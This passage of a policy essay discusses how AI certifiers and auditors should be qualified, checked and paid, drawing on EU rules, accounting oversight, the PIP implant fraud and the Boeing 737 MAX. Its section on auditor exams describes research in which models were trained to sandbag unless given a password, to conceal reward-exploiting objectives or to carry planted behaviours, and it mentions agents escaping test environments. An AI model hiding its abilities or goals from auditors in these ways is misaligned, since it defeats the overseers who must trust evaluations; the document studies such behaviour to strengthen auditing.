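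The certifier itself may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It also needs insurance, or an equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover. The insurance protects people harmed by a negligent audit, but a small non-profit with excellent testers might struggle to get enough cover to audit one of the world's largest companies.

### What the EU requires of notified bodies

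The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 31* requires EU notified bodies to have the "requisite competence in the specific field". A notified body must always have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff with experience of the relevant types of AI system and data, but the article sets no minimum number of years or training hours. The body must be independent of the developer, the developer's competitors and any other operator with an economic interest in the system. It also needs liability insurance, unless its member state takes on the liability or does the assessment itself.

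This wording will stay useful longer than a list of courses, because an authority can require an emergency physician for ranking systems and a different specialist for face recognition. But two countries could also accept very different staff as competent. The ISO standards may remove much of that difference, because EU law presumes that a certifier that meets a designated standard also meets whichever of the Act's conditions the standard covers.

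Article 31 also bars a notified body, its top managers and its assessors from direct involvement in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, apart from systems the body needs for its own operations. People who build such systems therefore cannot also assess them for a notified body, even though they may know the most about how the systems fail. Notified bodies have some time to find staff, because the obligations on high-risk AI in products such as medical devices now start on 2 August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

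### A licence with specialties

Brundage and colleagues propose a system closer to medical licensing for the people who audit frontier AI developers. Auditors would earn a basic accreditation covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then add endorsements in specialties such as capability evaluation, alignment, information security or biosecurity. An organisation could qualify partly by having accredited staff. Every audit would need deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, with further specialists for subjects such as biological weapons.

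Separate endorsements for each skill are better than one general licence because a certifier can see exactly which skill it lacks. To earn an endorsement in alignment, candidates should have to show that they can recognise a misaligned model, because attending a course would be little evidence that they can.

### Testing auditors on planted faults

Researchers have already built something close to such an exam. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), they trained a model to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in how its answers were graded, and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) in *AuditBench*. The result is encouraging, but the teams weren't given any models without a hidden objective, so an auditor who suspects every model would have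 had an advantage.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a harder exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute and others. "Sandbagging" is when a model hides its abilities during a test. A "red team" of three or four people prepared five models. Two performed below their ability on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were clean. Each sandbagging model had to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password on at least one test, to prove that it had the ability. The red team could also make the clean models look suspicious by giving them odd habits, such as switching languages, as long as their scores fell by no more than five points.

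A "blue team" of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. It also had a weaker model that it knew to be clean, for comparison. The exercise had two phases:

| Phase | Time | What the blue team could do | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 160 person-hours | Read the models' answers, try different prompts, examine their internal activity | 1 of 5 |
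| Two | 80 person-hours | Also train the models on up to 16 worked examples | 2 of 5 |

In the first phase, the team accused all three clean models and missed one of the two sandbaggers. It started the second phase without knowing its score, and in that phase it found the sandbagger it had missed. To win outright, it would have had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for both sandbaggers and at 50% or less for every clean model. It also had to support each accusation with evidence that a referee found clear.

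Tossing a coin for each model would have given 2.5 correct answers on average. The blue team came from a field with very few experienced testers, so its low score probably reflects the methods available in 2025 more than its members' ability. One team and a handful of models are also too few to estimate how often auditors would fail, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge. Still, a qualification requirement can't create a skill that nobody has, so if the best candidates can't tell whether a model is hiding its abilities, the certifier shouldn't certify that it isn't.

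### Turning the exercise into an exam

An exam needs more than five models. The table compares a candidate who guesses to a good candidate who classifies each model correctly 80% of the time, assuming that mistakes on different models are independent.

| Pass mark | Chance that the guesser passes | Chance that the good candidate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 3% | 33% |
| 4 of 5 | 19% | 74% |
| 15 of 20 | 2% | 80% |

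With five models, the certifier must either fail most good candidates or pass nearly one in five candidates who are guessing. Using twenty models solves most of that problem but takes a lot of work. Taylor and colleagues allowed 48 person-hours per model over the two phases, so twenty models would take 960 person-hours, or six weeks for a team of four.

The exam must also include plenty of models with no hidden quirks. In an experiment from *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor looked for quirks in models without knowing which ones had any. It correctly cleared an unaltered model in only 8% of trials when the prompt forbade the model to deny having a goal, and in about half of trials with two other prompts.

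False alarms matter even more in ordinary work, where most systems may be sound. Suppose one system in ten has a hidden fault, and an auditor catches 90% of the faulty systems but also flags half of the sound ones. Out of 100 systems, the auditor would flag nine faulty ones and 45 sound ones. The same auditor would score 90% on an exam that included only faulty models.

The method used to plant a fault also affects how hard it is to find. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 14 hidden behaviours into models, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in four ways, which gave 56 models, and had an AI agent investigate each model 16 times. The agent could make ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any of them was right. Its average success rate across sets of tools ranged from 51% for the easiest training method to 22% for the hardest,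 although the behaviours were the same. Candidates' scores are therefore comparable only if the models they investigate are equally hard.

Tools also made a large difference. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58% with the best tool, which used a second AI model to generate many varied texts for the suspect model to complete. A tool meant to make the suspect model more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because models then often reported faults they did not have. An exam result therefore applies to a team only with the tools and access it had during the exam. If the team passed with access to a model's internals, the result does not show that it could do the same job through a chat window.

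Human candidates can't take the same exam twice, since they would know the answers. The *AuditBench* models and their training data are public, so the models are good for practice but unsuitable for an exam. A certifier would have to keep its own models secret and replace them regularly, or split the cost of doing so with other certifiers.

Even a well-designed exam leaves out a lot. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely in training. The exam also doesn't show whether an auditor can get candid answers from a nervous engineer or notice that the company has withheld a document, and it can't show whether the auditor would report an unwelcome result even if that might lose the client.

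For the ranking system, a certifier could run a similar exam far more cheaply. It could give candidates the files from several hospital trials, some sound and some with a planted fault. In one file, nobody would have followed up the patients who went home. In another, some test patients would also be in the training data, and a third would include too few children to support the claim about them. A candidate could probably read such a file in a day or two, so the certifier could use twenty.

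### What a high bar costs

Raising the requirements can reduce the number of qualified people without making them better. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2022) studied occupations that some American states license and others do not. They estimate that licensing raises wages but reduces employment, and that customers pay more but value the resulting improvement at only about 80% of the price increase. They also estimate that licensing destroyed an average of 12% of an occupation's surplus, which is roughly what workers and customers gain from the work being available.

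The Minneapolis Fed's *The negative value of a job license* points out that these results concern occupations that states disagree about licensing, so they do not show that a state should let anyone perform surgery. The results also measure what customers will pay for, and an AI certifier's customer is usually the developer or the hospital. They would therefore leave out what a better examiner is worth to a patient whom the system ranks too low.

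Accountancy is a closer comparison, because many accountants are auditors. American states raised the education requirement for certified public accountants from 120 to 150 college credit hours at different times, and Barrios (2021) used those differences to estimate the effect in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*. Fewer people entered the profession, and the rule kept out strong candidates as well as weak ones. The number of first-time exam candidates fell by 15%, according to the advocacy group American Experiment, which quotes the same research in *Study finds increasing licensing requirements does not improve the quality of services*. Accountants who qualified under the new rule did no better on labour-market measures of quality than those who qualified under the old one, left public accounting at similar rates and wrote about as well.

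Cutting the requirement back to 120 hours seems to have had the opposite effect. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Reducing a Barrier to Entry* found that the cut was associated with about 25% more first-time candidates, while exam scores and pass rates stayed the same. None of these studies measured how many frauds accountants caught or missed, which would be the best test. But the extra hours didn't have to be in accounting, so it is not surprising that they added little. Requiring every AI auditor to have a doctorate could easily have the same result. Asking candidates to find planted faults is also a barrier, but it tests the work they will do.

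Whether strict qualification requirements are worthwhile depends on what happens to systems that nobody has time to examine. Suppose developers offer 100 faulty ranking systems. With modest requirements, there are enough examiners to check all 100, and they catch 80. With strict requirements, there are fewer examiners, who have time to check only 60 of the systems and catch 95% of those, or 57.

| | Faulty systems in use, if certificates are voluntary | Faulty systems in use, if a certificate is required for sale |
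|---|---|---|
| Modest bar | 20 | 20 |
| Strict bar | 43 | 3 |

If hospitals may buy uncertified systems and avoid only those that fail certification, the strict bar more than doubles the number of faulty systems in use. If the law requires a certificate, the strict bar works much better, but safe systems will also have to wait for an examiner. A voluntary scheme should therefore usually start with a modest bar and raise it as more people qualify. A mandatory scheme can reasonably start with a strict bar if it covers systems that could kill many people.

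### Finding enough people without lowering the standard

Independence rules further reduce the supply of qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that develop it, and that excluding all of them could leave too few auditors. They would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company under audit and require other team members to disclose theirs.

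Experts can remove a financial conflict by selling their shares, but this can be slow and leaves other conflicts in place. Former employees of a private company may be unable to sell at short notice. An expert with $2 million in shares that might double in value may prefer to keep them and turn down the audit. Those who do sell may still have friends at the company or hope to return to it. Someone who sells shares in one developer but keeps shares in its rival could also profit from refusing the first developer a certificate. The certifier should therefore ask about competitors too, which Article 31 also covers in its rules for notified bodies. Small holdings through a broad index fund are harder to avoid and matter much less.

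If selling is impractical, the expert can still answer a narrow technical question as a subcontractor. Brundage and colleagues suggest this for recent employees of AI companies when a long waiting period would exclude too many of them. For example, a former engineer could explain how the developer's logging software works without judging whether the system is safe. The risk is that the subcontractor does the real work and the lead auditor leads in name only. Requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings helps, and so would asking the lead to explain, without the subcontractor present, why the evidence supports them.

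The rules differ on how far a certifier may rely on outsiders. ISO/IEC 42006 forbids outsourcing for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, although a certifier can still contract individual auditors and experts. The AI Act lets notified bodies subcontract, but they remain fully responsible for the work, and the subcontractor must meet the conditions of Article 31. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 33 AI Act Subsidiaries of notified bodies and subcontracting*, the notified body also needs the developer's agreement. This protects trade secrets but also lets a developer reject the specialist most likely to find a problem. A certifier writing its own rules could accept objections only for a stated reason, such as a link to a competitor, and record each one.

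Graded licences do more to increase the supply of examiners. A newly qualified examiner could start with systems that arrange routine follow-up appointments and, after a few supervised cases, move on to systems that rank emergency patients. Brundage and colleagues would let people without accreditation do limited technical work on audits, and they see university researchers as a large source of new auditors because many already have the technical skills. Developers may look for the cheapest grade of examiner who can still issue a certificate, so the system's potential for harm should determine the grade required, and the certificate should state that grade.

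Qualifications should also expire, after a period that depends on the subject. Five years may be fine for the statistician who checks the ranking trial. Someone who tests frontier models for hidden behaviour should probably requalify every year, and sooner if developers release a kind of system the last exam didn't cover. To keep the cost down, the renewal exam could use only a few models, with newly discovered kinds of faults. An examiner who fails it could continue to certify older kinds of systems.

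## Checking certifiers and withdrawing their authority

A qualifying exam shows what a certifier can do when it knows it is being watched. A hospital that relies on its certificates needs to know how the certifier handles ordinary cases, when a deadline is close and it wants to keep the client. Someone must therefore keep checking the certifier after it qualifies and have the power to stop it from issuing certificates.

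The Dutch Accreditation Council (2025), which accredits certifiers in the Netherlands, has detailed rules for checking them and withdrawing their authority. These rules matter for AI because the council has accredited the first certifiers under the EU's AI Act.

### Checks before the first certificate

The council's assessors first read the certifier's manuals, personnel files and past reports. They may find that an examiner has no relevant training, or that nobody is responsible for following up with patients after they leave the emergency department. The assessors then visit the office and interview staff to find out whether they know and use the procedures.

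Next, they watch the certifier examine a real applicant. The council can choose which job to attend, so the certifier can't just present its best team. An observer who knows emergency medicine can notice when an auditor never asks how the developer knew which patients were in danger. However, people take more care when someone is watching. The observer should attend in person, because the Dutch Accreditation Council found that remote assessments lacked depth in some areas and stopped allowing more than two fully remote ones in a row.

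The accreditation decision adds a check on the assessors. An employee who took no part in the assessment reviews the file, and a committee advises the council's board. The board must consult its supervisors before departing from the committee's advice. These steps make it harder for assessors to favour a certifier they have grown friendly with. The accreditation lasts up to four years and covers only the activities in which the certifier has shown competence.

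### Checks while certificates are in force

Surveillance can reveal that a certifier has got worse. In each four-year cycle, the council carries out three surveillance assessments and a full reassessment, and looks at examples of the certifier's work each time. It might find that the only emergency physician has left, or that the files have become less detailed as the number of clients has grown. A new certifier cannot earn a lighter schedule during its first cycle.

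A back-check is a second, independent examination of a case that the certifier has already decided. The council's rules include a limited version, the "shadow assessment", in which an assessor works through a finished case with the people who handled it. The assessor can find that they drew the wrong conclusion from the evidence, but not that the developer withheld something, because the assessor uses almost the same information. A second team has to collect new evidence to discover that, for instance by contacting the patients who went home. Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat used back-checks of this kind on pollution auditors.

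Complaints come from people, such as nurses, patients and former employees, who see things that scheduled visits miss. The Dutch rules make complaining rather hard. A person must normally complete the certifier's own complaints procedure before going to the council, which can't always keep the person's identity secret. The council may act on an anonymous tip, but it won't tell the sender what happened, and it doesn't handle complaints about the products that a certifier's clients sell. A nurse who saw the ranking system put a heart attack patient last would probably give up. An AI certifier's overseer should accept reports of harm directly and work out for itself whether the system, the hospital or the certifier was at fault.

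### Suspension, withdrawal and liability

Suspension limits the damage while the overseer investigates. The council can suspend a certifier for up to six months, or a year in exceptional cases, and may first give it up to four weeks to fix the problem. A suspended certifier may not issue new certificates but must continue to supervise the systems it has already certified, so that hospitals aren't left with unsupervised systems.

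People who rely on a certifier's certificates also need to know when it is suspended. On 1 May 2012 the council suspended the certifier MKB Certificatie. Three months later, Stichting Incident Management Nederland, which accepted its certificates, complained in *MKB Certificatie suspended as certifying body* (2012) that the certifier had never told it about the suspension. Today the council publishes suspensions on its website and informs any authority that has designated the certifier.

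Withdrawal is for certifiers that cannot or will not recover, or that have committed fraud. Under the Dutch rules, any certificate with more than six months left must end within six months. That gives a hospital time to find another certifier, but it is far too long if there is evidence that the ranking system itself is dangerous. An objection does not delay the council's decision, so a certifier can't keep certifying just by appealing. California's law and the proposed FRONTIER Act also list grounds for revocation.

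Finally, people who were harmed can sue the certifier. A court can order the disclosure of records that no overseer asked for and make the certifier pay damages, but only after the harm has happened. Victims also can't easily get compensation from the accreditor, since the Dutch council accepts no liability for the accuracy of a certifier's decisions.

### How the PIP fraud escaped TÜV Rheinland

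The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial-grade silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received its implants before they came off the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015). PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, one of the German inspection companies that grew out of the boiler associations.

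TÜV Rheinland had to assess PIP's quality management system and the design file for its breast implants, and then audit the company periodically. It did not have to test any implants and never did, according to its *PIP breast implants* (2023). A woman who saw the certification mark could easily have assumed that someone had tested the implants.

According to TÜV Rheinland, PIP gave the auditors complete paperwork for the declared gel, including batch records and production instructions, and hid every trace of the other material. The founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered staff to hide the evidence from the auditors, who announced their visits in advance. Document review and observation both failed because PIP controlled what the auditors saw. An auditor who compared PIP's purchases of the declared gel with its implant sales might have noticed that the company had bought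 too little.

Courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland should have done more. In 2013 a German court in Frankenthal found no breach of duty, according to CMS's *PIP-case* (2017), but a French court found the certifier liable that year. CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* explains that the French court thought that a thorough inspection could have discovered the fraud and that the certifier owed a duty to distributors as well as patients. A French appeal court overturned this ruling in 2015, and hundreds of women had to repay their damages, according to Medical Xpress's *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015).

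In 2017 the EU's highest court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test products or examine a manufacturer's business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations. The court left the conditions for liability to national law. Taylor Wessing (2017) expected this to create more uncertainty because national courts apply different rules.

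German courts dismissed more than 240 claims against TÜV Rheinland, the last of them in 2023, and courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also rejected claims. In France, the Versailles appeal court cleared the company in January 2021. Four months later the Paris appeal court held it partly liable, because some evidence could have led it to take further measures from September 2006. TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021) disputes this and points out that the criminal courts had treated the company as a victim of PIP's fraud.

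A certifier whose duty begins only when it has suspicious evidence can also lower its chance of having to act by looking less hard. The law should therefore require some checks in every case. For the ranking system, the certifier should compare the software running in the hospital with the version it tested, without giving the developer time to switch versions first.

### Europe's device certifiers requalify

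From 2013, the EU had experts from the European Commission and other member states join national authorities in assessing each medical-device certifier. Before then, a country could designate a weak certifier on its own, and that certifier's certificates were valid across the EU. The EU also began requiring certifiers to make unannounced visits to manufacturers. Over the next few years, the number of certifiers fell from roughly 80 to fewer than 60. Some lost their designation, and others quit or narrowed their work.

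In 2017 the EU adopted new regulations for medical devices and diagnostic tests, and every certifier that wanted to work under them had to qualify again through a joint assessment. About 20 certifiers were due to apply on the first day of applications, but the Commission published the codes they needed to describe their expertise only one day earlier, according to Citeline's *EU Commission Issues A Last-Minute Implementing Regulation For Notified Bodies*. The first certifier did not qualify until January 2019.

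Manufacturers then had to compete for the few certifiers available. The EU postponed the start of the device rules from 2020 to 2021, citing the pandemic. In 2023 it extended many old certificates to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, because certifiers could not replace them in time. Citeline's *Commission Predicts 43 Notified Bodies Under MDR And 12 Under IVDR* reports that, after the deadlines changed, the Commission forecast 43 certifiers for devices and 12 for diagnostic tests.

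The number of certifiers fell from about 80 to 43 partly because Brexit removed the British ones from the count, so the fall doesn't prove that Europe got rid of the worst certifiers. Some of the remaining certifiers also hired more staff. But the delays were clearly bad for patients, because many devices stayed on sale for years with certificates issued under the rules that PIP had exploited. A government that makes certifiers requalify should publish the application requirements well in advance and start with the certifiers that handle the most dangerous products.

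### How the United States inspects its auditors

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, as a permanent inspector of American accounting firms. The PCAOB inspects firms with at least 100 listed clients every year, and those with fewer at least once every three years. It must publish a report on each inspection.

PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) describes a review of 64 of the firm's audits. Inspectors picked 48 because of their risk and 12 at random. A special team chose the other four to study topics such as work that the firm had sent to offshore centres. The inspectors examined part of each audit file, usually the most complex or riskiest part. In three audits, they found that Deloitte had signed its opinion without enough evidence. In one of these, it had tested too small a sample of a business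 unit's revenue.

The inspectors see the auditor's file and the client's public statements, but not the client's own books. They can therefore tell that an opinion lacked support but often can't tell whether the accounts were wrong. The PCAOB also has to keep its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for 12 months and may publish them only if the firm fails to fix the problems. The PCAOB (2026) published such criticisms on 1 September 2026 by expanding two earlier reports. The prospect of embarrassment gives firms a good reason to fix the problems, but their clients may spend a year relying on controls that the PCAOB knows to be weak.

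Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits they reviewed at the four largest audit firms in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Flook, 2026) gives the 2025 rate for each firm: 5% at Deloitte and at Ernst & Young, 9% at PricewaterhouseCoopers and 13% at KPMG. The rates at the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, were 34% and 33%.

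These results came out during a fight over the PCAOB's independence. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, then replaced all but one of its board members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) asks whether the audits improved or the PCAOB became more lenient.

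The post's evidence for leniency is circumstantial, and the post itself calls any answer speculative. Firms have 30 days to challenge a draft report, and the process is secret. The PCAOB dated all four big firms' reports the same day in 2025 but spread them over nine weeks in 2026, which could mean that some firms had persuaded the board to drop findings. Unlike the year before, the PCAOB also published no study explaining the improvement. The post puts the odds of such a large fall happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. That makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out a change in which audits the inspectors chose, and the PCAOB itself warns that its results are not necessarily comparable from year to year.

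The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which gives the audit profession's view, credits the firms with meaningful progress. Inspectors still find faults. Besides faulting a high share of audits at BDO and Grant Thornton, they faulted 66% of the brokerage-firm audits they inspected in 2025, down from more than 75% a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). But one would also expect these results if the PCAOB had gone easy only on the largest and most influential firms.

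The randomly selected audits allow a cleaner comparison, but the sample is small. None of the 24 Deloitte audits that inspectors chose at random in 2024 and 2025 had a serious deficiency. A firm with serious deficiencies in one out of ten audits would still get this result about 8% of the time. To settle the dispute, experienced reviewers could grade a mix of 2023 and 2025 files without knowing the inspectors' findings. If they found the newer audits no better, the inspectors had probably become more lenient. An AI overseer should plan for this test from the start by keeping its old files and recording every finding its board removes and why.

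### Europe's first AI certifiers

A certifier that wants to become a notified body under the AI Act usually first proves its competence by obtaining accreditation. A national authority then designates it and notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object, or two months if the certifier proved its competence without accreditation. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains that the certifier may not perform the Act's third-party assessments until the objection period ends.

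A certifier that loses its accreditation may keep its designation for a while. In July 2025 the Dutch accreditation council narrowed an accreditation held by the Dutch arm of BSI, a British certification company. The labour minister narrowed the matching designation, which covered products other than AI systems, only in November, according to Staatscourant's *Besluit van de Minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2025). Certifiers can request such cuts themselves, so the cut doesn't show that BSI did anything wrong. But a four-month gap could be dangerous after a serious failure.

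In March 2026, the German company DEKRA (2026) and, two weeks later, BSI (2026) announced AI Act accreditations from the Dutch council. Both accreditations cover systems that identify people at a distance, infer their emotions or sort them into categories from their physical traits or behaviour. Neither covers the hospital's ranking system. Both announcements mention only accreditation, so DEKRA overstated its authority when it said it was "authorized" to conduct assessments, unless a member state had also designated it.

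BSI calls its accreditation "temporary", which has a specific meaning in the Dutch rules. A certifier may need accreditation to be designated, but may not be allowed to do the work until it is designated, so the accreditor has no work to observe. The council therefore carries out all its other usual checks and grants accreditation for one year. Once the certifier is designated, the council observes its first job and examines the file. If this goes well, the accreditation becomes regular, but if it doesn't happen in time, the accreditation expires automatically. Until the council has observed its work, BSI has shown that it has suitable staff and procedures, but not that it can assess a biometric system.

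The new deadlines make that first job harder to find. DEKRA had urged manufacturers to get certified before the obligations for high-risk systems began in August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for biometric systems and other high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. BSI's accreditation will expire around March 2027, about nine months before any developer has to comply. Berendt and colleagues point out that many biometric developers will also be able to check their own systems if they follow harmonised standards. BSI may therefore struggle to find a customer in time. An accreditor could avoid this problem by watching the certifier assess a practice case with known faults.

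The new regulation lets existing certifiers of medical devices and other products assess AI in those products for 18 months from 27 July 2026, provided their current designation covers certain conditions of the AI Act, including the rules on independence and expert staff in Article 31. They must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. A certifier that waits until then could easily miss the start of the obligations about six months later, because the Dutch council alone can take six months to decide on an accreditation, or a year if problems arise.

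The EU has tried to avoid the worst of the earlier delays. Where the product laws allow it, a certifier can make a single application under those laws and the AI Act, and one AI Act designation will cover all the product laws under which it already works. Codes for the type of product and the underlying AI technology also let an authority approve a certifier for one technology but not another. A shortage of certifiers is still likely. Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reports a warning from the association of medical-device certifiers that a shortage could hinder the AI Act. The association's members would gain from faster approval, but the history of the device rules supports the warning.

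### Why a few back-checks prove little

Suppose 5% of a certifier's certificates are unsound, meaning that it should have refused them. If an overseer checks *n* certificates at random and always recognises an unsound one, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. The overseer would have to check 59 certificates for that chance to reach 95%. A certifier that issues 12 certificates a year has only a 46% chance of being caught in a given year, even if the overseer checks all of them.

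| Share of certificates that are unsound | Back-checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Chance of finding one in 12 back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 93% |
| 10% | 29 | 72% |
| 5% | 59 | 46% |
| 1% | 299 | 11% |

In the other 54% of years, all 12 certificates are sound, so the overseer hasn't missed anything. The certifier was either lucky with its applicants or made mistakes only where they didn't matter. It will take almost five years to issue 59 certificates, and by then its examiners and methods may have changed, and it will be assessing different AI systems.

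Back-checkers also make mistakes. If they recognise only four out of five unsound certificates, they need 74 checks instead of 59, and their chance of finding an unsound certificate in 12 checks falls to 39%. An overseer that chooses the riskiest cases, as the PCAOB mostly does, finds more faults but cannot use the result to estimate how often the certifier is wrong.

Finding one unsound certificate doesn't prove that a certifier is bad. If only 1% of a certifier's certificates were unsound, an overseer that back-checked 59 of them would have a 45% chance of finding at least one. An overseer that withdrew a certifier's authority after any mistake would eventually close most good certifiers.

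### Overseeing a certifier with few applicants

When a certifier issues only a dozen certificates a year, the overseer should back-check all of them, because each one matters and the cost is manageable. To judge the certifier itself, the overseer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the number of certificates.

Planted faults are the most efficient source of evidence about a certifier. Suppose one applicant in ten has a serious fault and the certifier misses half of these faults, so about 5% of its certificates are unsound. The overseer could slip ten faulty applications into the certifier's ordinary work and investigate if it passes three or more. This would trigger an investigation about 95% of the time, compared with 7% for a better certifier that misses only one fault in ten. Ten planted cases can therefore reveal more about a certifier than 59 back-checks, because every planted case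 tests whether it notices a fault.

The certifier must not be able to tell which cases are fake. This is feasible for ranking systems if a few hospitals and developers agree to submit altered trial files under their own names. A fake applicant would not work for frontier models, because the few companies that build them are too well known. But one of those companies could work with the overseer to plant a fault in a real application, such as by switching off a safeguard in the test version. The overseer would have to reveal the fault before anyone relied on the certificate.

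The overseer should also count how often certified systems make dangerous errors in use. Twelve certificates are a small sample, but one certified ranking system might be used in forty hospitals. If each hospital has 50,000 visits a year and 3% of patients have a life-threatening condition, together they see about 5,000 such patients a month. A system that ranked one in 200 of these patients dangerously low, the most the limit allows, would miss about 25 a month. Twice that rate would produce about 50 misses, and a system within the limit would be very unlikely to reach that number by chance. Hospitals would need to follow up the patients they send home and report every miss to the overseer, since the developer and the certifier both have reasons to keep the number low.

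The overseer cannot wait for catastrophic harms to become frequent enough to count before it judges a certifier. It can instead collect near misses, such as failed filters and agents that got out of a test environment, and check whether the certifier should have found the weakness beforehand. It should also attend part of every audit, which is feasible at this scale. After one serious error, it should find the cause and re-examine every certificate that relied on the same method or person. If the certifier hid the error, the overseer has sufficient reason to withdraw its authority, even if the sample of its work is small.

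None of this will deter a certifier that the government cannot do without. If only two bodies can assess frontier models, withdrawing one's authority could leave half the applicants waiting, and officials will be tempted to overlook its failures. The overseer should therefore arrange a replacement before it needs one. It could pay a second certifier to keep qualified staff available, or maintain a small examination team of its own, and require certifiers to store their files in a form another body can use. It should also be able to suspend a certifier's authority in one specialty at a time, so a certifier with a weak security team can keep assessing ranking systems while another body takes over its security work.

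## Deciding who chooses and pays the certifier

The threat of losing its authority will keep a certifier honest only if it could lose more from a false pass than from an honest refusal, and often it couldn't. A testing firm that refuses to certify the ranking system may lose the developer's business next year, but if it wrongly passes the system, it may never hear about the patients who were harmed. How strong this temptation is depends mostly on who chooses the certifier and who pays it.

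| Who certifies | What an adverse finding costs the certifier | What the certifier gains from it |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's own staff | The goodwill of the managers who set their pay | Little, except less blame if the product fails |
| A firm the applicant hires | Future fees from this applicant, and perhaps from others who hear about it | A name for strictness, which pays only if buyers care |
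| A certifier assigned from a pool | Nothing, if the fee is fixed and the applicant can't reject the certifier | A better record, and higher pay if someone checks accuracy and rewards it |
| Government staff | No fees, but complaints from the applicant and sometimes from ministers | Protection from blame for a disaster |
| An insurer | The premium | Fewer claims to pay |

### Boeing's own staff and the 737 MAX

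The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees approve some of the work on its behalf. These employees know the design better than a visiting inspector could. The FAA used to appoint them individually, and they reported to it directly. Under the arrangement that Boeing joined in 2009, Boeing chose them and its managers handled much of the contact with the FAA. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 of these employees.

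Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated the nose was too high. The House transportation committee's report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), shows that some of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew things the FAA didn't. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. In 2015, one of the employees acting for the FAA asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set off the software, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design.

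During development, Boeing also increased how far the software could move the tail's stabiliser, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and let it act at low speeds. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know this when they agreed to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials, although a jury later acquitted the only one prosecutors charged.

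Boeing stood to lose a lot of money if MAX pilots needed simulator training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft in that case. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the responding employees who acted for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. An engineer who insisted on a second sensor might have delayed the aircraft and annoyed everyone on the programme, and nobody would have known if the sensor had prevented crashes.

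FAA engineers might have missed the fault too. The technical pilots weren't acting for the FAA, and an international review found that separate groups within the agency had received information about MCAS in fragments. But the delegation made it easier for a Boeing manager to receive bad news without passing it on to the FAA.

Congress tightened the rules in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and must review critical design features before delegating their certification. These employees may speak to the FAA directly, and managers who interfere with them face penalties. In 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress found that Boeing's new structure had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, because managers could still affect these employees' salaries and the order of layoffs. The FAA also took back the final inspection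 of each new MAX in 2019. It returned part of that work to Boeing in September 2025, and the two began alternating weeks.

A developer's engineers can still do much of the testing of the ranking system, but they shouldn't sign the certificate. They should run the tests the certifier specifies. The certifier should choose which tests to repeat and should be able to question any engineer without a manager present.

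### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than S&P's. After S&P started charging them too, its ratings rose and the gap closed.

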